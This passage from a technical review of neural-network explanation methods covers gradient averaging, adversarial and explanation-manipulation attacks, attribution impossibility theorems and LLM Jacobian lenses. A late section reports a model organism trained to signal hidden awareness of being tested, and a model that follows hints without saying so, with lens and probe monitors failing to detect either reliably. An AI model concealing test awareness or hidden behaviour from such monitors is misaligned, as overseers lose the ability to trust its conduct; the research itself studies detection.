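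The replicators caused some of the problems themselves. They acknowledge that they were wrong to trust ranks without checking for frequency and to treat the largest entries as the most meaningful. Their main measure was also a poor test of the J-lens, because Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens through most of the network. The replicators didn't test for unspoken intermediate concepts, where the J-lens has its advantage. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text, as the original recipe does, helped the J-lens in early layers, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

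These mistakes don't fully explain the J-lens's poor results. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose, although the replicators tested this at only one fairly late layer of GPT-2 small. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as the tuned-lens paper had noted. These results suggest that the J-lens adds little for next-token prediction in small GPT-2 models.

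Replications on larger open models were more successful. *JLence*, a personal code repository, reports that five of six main findings held up in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th through the middle layers. The J-lens's advantage seemed to depend on model size. In the middle of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens matched the final prediction at least as often as the J-lens, but at layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens matched it 11% of the time and the logit lens 3%.

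The sixth finding was that removing J-space content harms flexible reasoning more than automatic skills. In Gemma-2-9B, removing J-space directions lowered multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing random directions lowered it by 32%, so the damage wasn't specific to J-space. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector also changed the model's answer about Germany's capital from Berlin to Beijing, which suggests the "France" vector partly represents European countries in general.

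Wang and Reid followed the original recipe more closely, with 1,000 texts, to obtain the "Italy" readout described earlier. They also found that conclusions can depend on the measure, since two results from a simple count of the lens's top eight words disappeared when they used a fuller inventory of concepts. They therefore accept a readout only if the concept ranks well above chance and changing its direction has the predicted effect. The list of commas and spaces could pass the first check on an ordinary next-token test but would probably fail the second.

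### Is the discarded noise real?

Averaging may also discard structure that the network uses. Adversarial examples show that slopes which look like noise can control a network's decision. Suppose an image has 150,528 values, each with a slope of 0.001 or −0.001 in no visible pattern. Changing every value by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the output by 0.004, while changing each by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output moves it by 1.5. An attacker could use this gradient to change the classification, even though it would look like static to a person.

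SmoothGrad keeps slopes that are the same at all the noisy copies and shrinks those that change from copy to copy. An attack on the original image can still use the slopes it shrinks, so someone who relied on the smoothed map would underestimate how easily the image can be attacked.

Adversarial training teaches networks to resist such attacks by showing them altered images with the correct labels. Their gradients tend to resemble the object, even without averaging. This confirms that the static belongs to the ordinary network, since different training removes much of it. It also shows that a network can recognize objects without the static, though often less accurately.

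In 2023, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argued that a robust network responds less to changes that lead away from realistic images than to changes that lead from one realistic image to another. They proved that the gradient of such a network lies approximately along the data manifold, the set of realistic images, which would explain why the gradient looks meaningful. They found this kind of robustness, along with gradients that resembled those of a generative model of images, in networks trained in three different ways. Too much robustness lowered both accuracy and this resemblance.

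If two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every real image, the functions 100x₁ − 99x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ agree on all real images. Raising x₁ by 0.01 and lowering x₂ by 0.01 increases the first function by 1.99 and leaves the second unchanged. Training that penalizes sensitivity to input changes favours the second function, whose gradient, (0.5, 0.5), points along the line x₁ = x₂, where the real images lie.

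On this account, much of the static in a derivative map describes how a network treats images that never occur naturally. That matters to someone worried about attackers, but someone who wants to know what distinguishes real cats from real dogs can ignore it. This argument is weaker when imperceptible patterns in real photographs help predict the class, because a network may then use them on ordinary images too.

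The reply also doesn't justify SmoothGrad in particular. Averaging leaves the gradient of 100x₁ − 99x₂ unchanged, because that gradient is the same at every point. Unlike robust training, which changes the function, SmoothGrad only averages the gradients of the existing one. It does give an exact account of a deployed system if that system averages its outputs over the same noise before answering.

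### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

An attacker can also manipulate the explanation. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, warns that a developer who doesn't want to remove a model's bias could use imperceptible changes to the input to present whatever explanation suits them. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, by Dombrowski and colleagues, demonstrates such attacks. They chose a target map, such as the map of an unrelated image, and adjusted a photograph's pixels to bring its map closer to the target, with a penalty for changing the network's output. This search relies on curvature, which rectifiers lack, so they used a smoothed version of the rectifier while searching.

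The rippled function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) shows why such attacks are possible. Moving x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the output by only 0.00314, but the slope goes from 11 to −9. The exact average of the slope over noise with σ = 0.005 is about 1 at both points, so this attack would fail against the averaged slope.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing made real maps harder to manipulate. Their preferred defence computes the explanation with rounded rectifiers, which needs only one backward pass. It is closely related to SmoothGrad. A rectifier's slope is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its input, and averaging over noise turns this step into a gradual rise. For a single unit and a particular noise distribution, the average is exactly the slope of the rounded rectifier.

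The theoretical guarantee is weak for images, however. By the earlier robustness bound, moving an image a distance d changes the exact SmoothGrad explanation by at most 0.8Gd/σ, where G is the length of the largest gradient. Two averaged gradients can't differ by more than 2G, so the bound is informative only if d is below 2.5σ. For σ = 0.1 and an image of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, d reaches that limit when every value changes by about 0.0006, a sixth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Larger changes can still be invisible, and the bound doesn't rule out that they change the explanation completely.

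An attacker who knows that the explanation is an average can also include the averaging in the search for an altered image. A developer who controls the model doesn't need to alter the image. They can change the explanation through the softmax shift or by giving the model steep slopes in directions along which real images never vary, and averaging doesn't undo either change.

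## What averages say about a single decision

Someone who wants to understand one output of a network needs to know how the network responded to the input that produced it. A derivative averaged over many inputs can be accurate as an average, stable and free of artefacts, and still misdescribe the network's response to that one.

### A worked case

Let the output be

y = c · min(x, 1),

where x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Independently of x, c is 1 for 90% of inputs and −1 for the other 10%. The output follows x up to 1 and then saturates, and c decides whether x pushes it up or down. Now take the input x = 2 with c = −1, where the output is −1.

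| Quantity | Value | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient in x | 0 | What would a tiny change in x do to this output? |
| Noise average over x, σ = 1 | −0.16 | What is the slope of the best straight line through the outputs at noisy copies of x? |
| Integrated gradients from x = 0 | −1 | How much does this output change as x goes from 0 to 2? |
| Population mean slope | 0.4 | How steeply does the output rise with x, averaged over all inputs? |
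| Population mean slope times x | +0.8 | How much does the output change as x goes from 0 to 2, averaged over both values of c? |

Setting x to 0 in this input changes the output from −1 to 0, so the true effect of x is −1. Integrated gradients also gives −1. The population average is 0.4, which has the wrong sign. It is the average sign, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, multiplied by 0.5, the fraction of inputs at which the output responds to x.

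The +0.8 is still correct as the average effect of x among all inputs with x = 2, since the effect is 1 for 90% of them and −1 for the other 10%. The product matches this average only because x is uniformly distributed over exactly the interval from 0 to 2 and is independent of c. With another distribution of x, the mean slope would weight the steep and flat parts differently.

Integrated gradients succeeds here because only x changes. Suppose the researcher also treats c as a feature and chooses the baseline x = 0, c = 1, since 1 is the usual value of c. Along the straight line, c falls from 1 to −1 while x rises from 0 to 2. The slope in x equals c until x reaches 1, so it falls from 1 to 0 over the first half of the line and stays at 0 over the second. Its average is 0.25, which gives x a score of 0.5 and leaves −1.5 for c. The scores correctly sum to −1, but the score for x now has the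 wrong sign because it includes positive slopes from values of c that this input doesn't have.

### Straight-line fits over different neighbourhoods

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain in general why such methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network, but differ in where they fit it and how they measure the error. SmoothGrad fits it over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, integrated gradients over copies scaled by a random number between 0 and 1, and LIME over copies with some features switched off.

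The gradient-based methods measure error as the squared difference between the network's slopes and the linear model's. With one feature, the method chooses w to minimize E[(f′(X) − w)²], where X is a random point in the neighbourhood. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = E[f′(X)], the average slope, and the remaining error is the variance of the slopes. Han and colleagues apply this to single inputs, but the same algebra covers a population average, whose neighbourhood is the whole dataset. In the worked case, the remaining error is 0 for the gradient, 0.25 for the path average and 0.34 for the population average.

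They also prove that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where it fits badly, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Every explanation is one of those linear models, so its error is at least d at some input, and it fits badly in a neighbourhood containing that input.

With c = −1, for example, the function is −min(x, 1). Every line is off by at least 0.25 somewhere between 0 and 2. The line −0.25 − 0.5x achieves this minimum, with errors of 0.25 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The linearization at x = 2 is the constant −1, which is exact down to x = 1 but off by 1 at x = 0. If the function is linear, d is zero and the theorem implies nothing useful. The theorem also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters, because it may contain only inputs that nobody will ever ask about.

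The choice of neighbourhood also determines which method does best in a test. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then changed the features each method ranked least important. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input and LIME were among the best methods. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

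One recommendation is to choose a method that would recover the weights of a linear model exactly. For continuous data, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad over integrated gradients. Integrated gradients returns each weight multiplied by its input, which is a fault only if the user wants the model's slopes rather than each input's contribution to the output.

### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees a feature's score and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near this input, for example that raising the feature raises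 the output, or that it lowers it. They prove that no rule based on the score can be guaranteed to beat guessing if the method is complete and linear. The theorem also covers SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value.

The first assumption is that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of feature values that the question is about. The second is that the set of models the user considers possible includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines further away. Rectifier networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

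Two models with a single feature illustrate the proof. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.2 at x = 0.8, then rises with slope 1, passing through 0 at x = 1. The second model is the first multiplied by −1. In both, f(1) − f(0) = 0, so the feature's score must be 0 by completeness. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. A rule based only on the score must answer "rising" with the same probability p for both models, so it is right with probability p for the first and 1 − p for the second.

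The full proof builds such pairs for any two local behaviours and any score. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input, attach a straight segment further out, and tilt that segment until the average output over the baseline produces the score they want. For several features, they build each model as a sum of one-feature functions and use linearity to adjust each score separately.

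The theorem doesn't cover SmoothGrad or averaged Jacobians, because they aren't complete. It also concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it doesn't establish how often a trained network behaves like one of these pairs. In the two-model example, the plain gradient is 1 for one model and −1 for the other, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds if the change in question is small enough. The score of 0 correctly describes the effect of moving x to the baseline, but it doesn't show how the output changes near x = 1.

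Bilodeau and colleagues try to show that failures are common even among simple models. They consider f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. Their calculation also requires the average of x over the baseline to be zero, but their statement omits this condition. Without it, the signs can disagree much less often. For example, they disagree only about 2% of the time when n = 2 and the only baseline is 0.8. The result depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input.

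### Tests of the theorem and replies to it

The experiments are better evidence about real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 test examples per network. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and which features the output was unusually sensitive to. They found the correct answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the network.

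SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test treated single pixels as features, which requires more precision than most uses of a saliency map. A map can be unreliable about a single pixel and still show correctly that the network relied on the dog in a photo.

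As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the output either never responds to a feature or moves by at least 0.01 somewhere within a range of 0.05, and its slope never exceeds 1. To move by 0.01, the output must differ from its starting value over a stretch at least 0.01 wide, so a query at a random point in the range finds the change with a probability of at least 0.2. Eleven queries then find it more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and they estimate that ten pixels would require roughly 20,000.

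*Sum-of-Parts (2023)* plays down the theorem, saying it is unsurprising that linear explanations fail on highly nonlinear models. It presents its own impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, as more worrying, and proposes scoring groups of features as a remedy. The criticism isn't entirely fair, because the theorem needs a rich class of possible models, but the model being explained can be simple, as in the two-model example, where each function has a single corner.

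Single-point derivatives have a similar limit. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction, where complexity is how well the set can fit random labels. A gradient is highly informative for linear functions, because the value and gradient at one point determine the whole function. It isn't informative at all for differentiable functions in general, because the function that best fits the random labels can always be bent in a tiny region around the input to match the gradient given by the explanation, without changing its values at the labelled points.

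Günther and colleagues say that many of their negative results apply to anything computed from the gradient at the input. Noise and path averages also use gradients at other points, so extending the results to them requires a separate argument. The positive results are more useful in practice. A gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the function has small slopes and little curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input.

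*The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* shows that when features are strongly correlated, models that fit equally well can rank those features in opposite orders, so no single ranking can be faithful to all of these models. This matters if an explanation is expected to hold after retraining, but it doesn't prevent a faithful account of one decision by one fixed model.

### Exact linear maps for one prompt

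If averages blur individual cases, one might look for a linear map made for a single input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes one that reproduces a language model's output almost exactly. The method freezes three kinds of nonlinear quantity at the values they take on a given prompt: the numbers that normalization layers divide by, the attention weights, and one factor in each gated feed-forward block. Everything that remains is linear. Many open models add no constant terms in their layers, so the final vector is

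y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its "detached Jacobian", the Jacobian that backpropagation returns when it treats the frozen quantities as constants.

Golden tested this on models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The typical error was about one part in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and one part in a thousand with 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output, because the true function isn't linear. A few directions dominated the detached matrices, and some of these correspond to recognizable words. For example, Llama 3.2 continues the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The leading output directions for this prompt included "most" and "one", and the leading input directions included "bridge" and "Marin".

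Exact reconstruction is a weaker test than it seems. For any function that maps a nonzero vector x to an output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) also maps x exactly to y. This matrix has rank one and contains no information about how the function works. Golden's matrices are more meaningful because they are built from the model's own weights and attention patterns, but their tiny reconstruction error only confirms that the frozen calculation reproduces the model's output.

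A map that reproduces a network's output exactly can still mispredict interventions. Golden freezes the gate, one of the two numbers that a gated block multiplies, and keeps the other as a variable. Suppose the variable is 2 and the gate is 3. The frozen map has a slope of 3 for the variable and 0 for the gate, and it reproduces the output, 6, exactly. It correctly predicts that setting the variable to zero lowers the output by 6. But it also predicts that setting the gate to zero does nothing, when this would lower the output by 6 as well.

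Attention has the same problem, because replacing a word can change which positions a head attends to, and a map with frozen attention weights leaves that effect out. Golden says that the reconstruction holds only at the prompt itself, not at nearby inputs. The detached Jacobian decomposes a calculation that has already happened, and gives less information than the ordinary gradient about what a small change would do.

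### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues also explain one prediction at a time, but with single-point derivatives. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian of the model's final vector with respect to the embedding of token t. They choose a direction v in the final layer and score each token by ‖vᵀJₜ‖, which measures the furthest that a small change of fixed size to the token's embedding could move the final vector along v. One backward pass gives every token's score.

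They propose three directions. The Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a chosen word, so it measures influence on that word's logit. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector, whose length controls how confident the prediction is. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step most changes the whole probability distribution. Adding the same term to every logit in the unembedding doesn't change this direction, so the Fisher Scope, unlike the Semantic Scope, isn't affected by the softmax shift that can corrupt a logit's gradient.

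In the test described earlier, which deletes the highest-scoring tokens, these methods matched or beat gradient times input and integrated gradients almost everywhere. More surprisingly, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did at least as well as methods that use the correct next word, even without that information. Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better guide to causal relevance than influence on one logit. A simpler explanation may be that when the correct word already has a high probability, almost any disruption will lower it, so a method can do well by finding tokens whose removal disrupts the prediction in general. The test can't show why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

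The test also averages over many predictions, so a good result doesn't show that the explanation of any one prediction is right. In one case study, the Semantic Scope attributes a small Llama model's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Liu and colleagues present this as a sign of possible political bias. A high attribution score means that the logit is sensitive to a token, but the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether "Columbia" raised or lowered the logit for "liberal". Rerunning the model with another university in place of "Columbia" would show the direction of the effect.

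### Circuits vary between prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging attribution scores over many prompts for one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested how well such a circuit describes what the model does on each prompt, using five models and six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. It scored the model's parts with EAP-IG on every prompt and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's shared circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

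The shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's own circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. With RelP, the figures were 78.4% and 4.5%. Coverage was lower when only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit counted as shared. These made up 38.5% of an individual circuit on average, and almost no neuron appeared in as many as 85% of the circuits.

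Much the same components appear whatever the task, which makes the high figure for components less reassuring. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. A component circuit therefore fits most prompts but shows little of what is distinctive about any of them. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but they left out most of the neurons that scored highly on a given prompt.

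Some of the variation between neuron circuits may come from errors in the scores. These models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 feed-forward neurons, so a top-10% circuit contains at least 22,900 of them, and many must have scores close to the cut-off. Small errors would move neurons in and out of the circuit even if the model did the same thing every time. The circuit also depends heavily on the method used to find it. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

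### The Jacobian lens as a detector

The J-lens applies one averaged matrix to individual prompts, so researchers can test it as a detector by checking whether its readout on a prompt reveals what the model is doing on that prompt. This is difficult because they need an independent way to know what the model is doing. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognized that someone was testing it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt by whether the model recognized a test.

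They fitted the lens to the original model, so that the lens couldn't learn what the symbol meant, and applied it to the trained model's activations before the symbol appeared. Each readout added up the probabilities that the lens gave to words about evaluation, and some also subtracted those for words about ordinary use. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the symbol scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

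| Prompts | Readout with Anthropic's word list | Best of 22 readouts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH, reasoning questions | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench, a test of evaluation awareness | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers, another such test | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The 0.717 is probably optimistic, because it comes from the readout that did best on these same prompts, at the position in the text where the lens worked best. The BBH result is hard to interpret because the opening word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The other methods did no better. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and a model trained to answer questions about activations had 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is reliable. The comparison may explain part of the failure,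 because training can change a model's activations in ways that a lens fitted to the original model doesn't capture.

Even the highest figure in the table would be a weak basis for judging one conversation. The model produced the symbol on 14.8% of the WildChat prompts. If the lens scores for prompts with and without the symbol followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.821 would allow a threshold that classifies about 74% of each group correctly. Only about a third of the conversations it flagged would contain the symbol, because the group without it is much larger.

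A reader of the J-lens paper ran a pre-registered test on a different behaviour, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, and a baseline that only counted words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the pre-registered margin. When the tester removed the hints but kept the old labels, so that there was no hidden behaviour left to find, the lens scored 0.591. The tester counted this as chance, but the interval of 0.532 to 0.659 excludes 0.5, so the score may partly reflect which questions tend to go with hint-following.

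### A procedure for one decision

Explaining a single decision starts with a question precise enough to have a checkable answer, such as "Would the model have approved this loan if the applicant's savings had been 5,000 higher and everything else the same?" Unlike "Why did the model refuse this loan?", this question specifies the output, the feature, the new value and what stays fixed. The size of the change determines which derivative is relevant. For a very small change, it is the gradient. For a larger one, it is the average derivative along a path where only that feature changes. A population average can't be used to answer either question, but it can help in choosing which features to ask about.

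If the explanation includes an average, the next step is to report its spread. In the worked case, no input has the mean slope of 0.4. The slope is 1 for 45% of inputs, 0 for 50% and −1 for 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.58. From these figures, a reader can tell that the average may have the wrong sign for a particular input. For a J-lens direction, a researcher can compute the slope of a word's score along that direction in a few hundred contexts, then see where the slope for the prompt in question falls among them.

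*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026), written by some of the researchers behind the informativeness results, proposes a format for this kind of report. Each explanation comes with a card that states plainly where it holds. In the paper's example, an applicant without savings is denied a loan based on a decision tree, and the explanation is a recommendation to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the recommendation also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result. The provider has to work out these limits, so the applicant doesn't have to guess them. The paper's cards cover tables with a modest number of features, and finding such limits for an image or a long prompt would be much harder.

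The last step is to make the change and run the model again. In the worked case, running the model with x = 0 and c = −1 gives an output of 0 instead of −1, which shows the sign of the effect. For a language model, the change could be replacing a word in the prompt or swapping one concept's direction for another. A change of equal size in a random direction would show how much of the effect any disturbance could produce. Parts that can stand in for each other have to be changed together, as with redundant edges in a circuit, and the replacement should be realistic. If an intervention that matches the question contradicts the attribution, the intervention's result is the correct one, because it is the quantity the attribution was meant to estimate.
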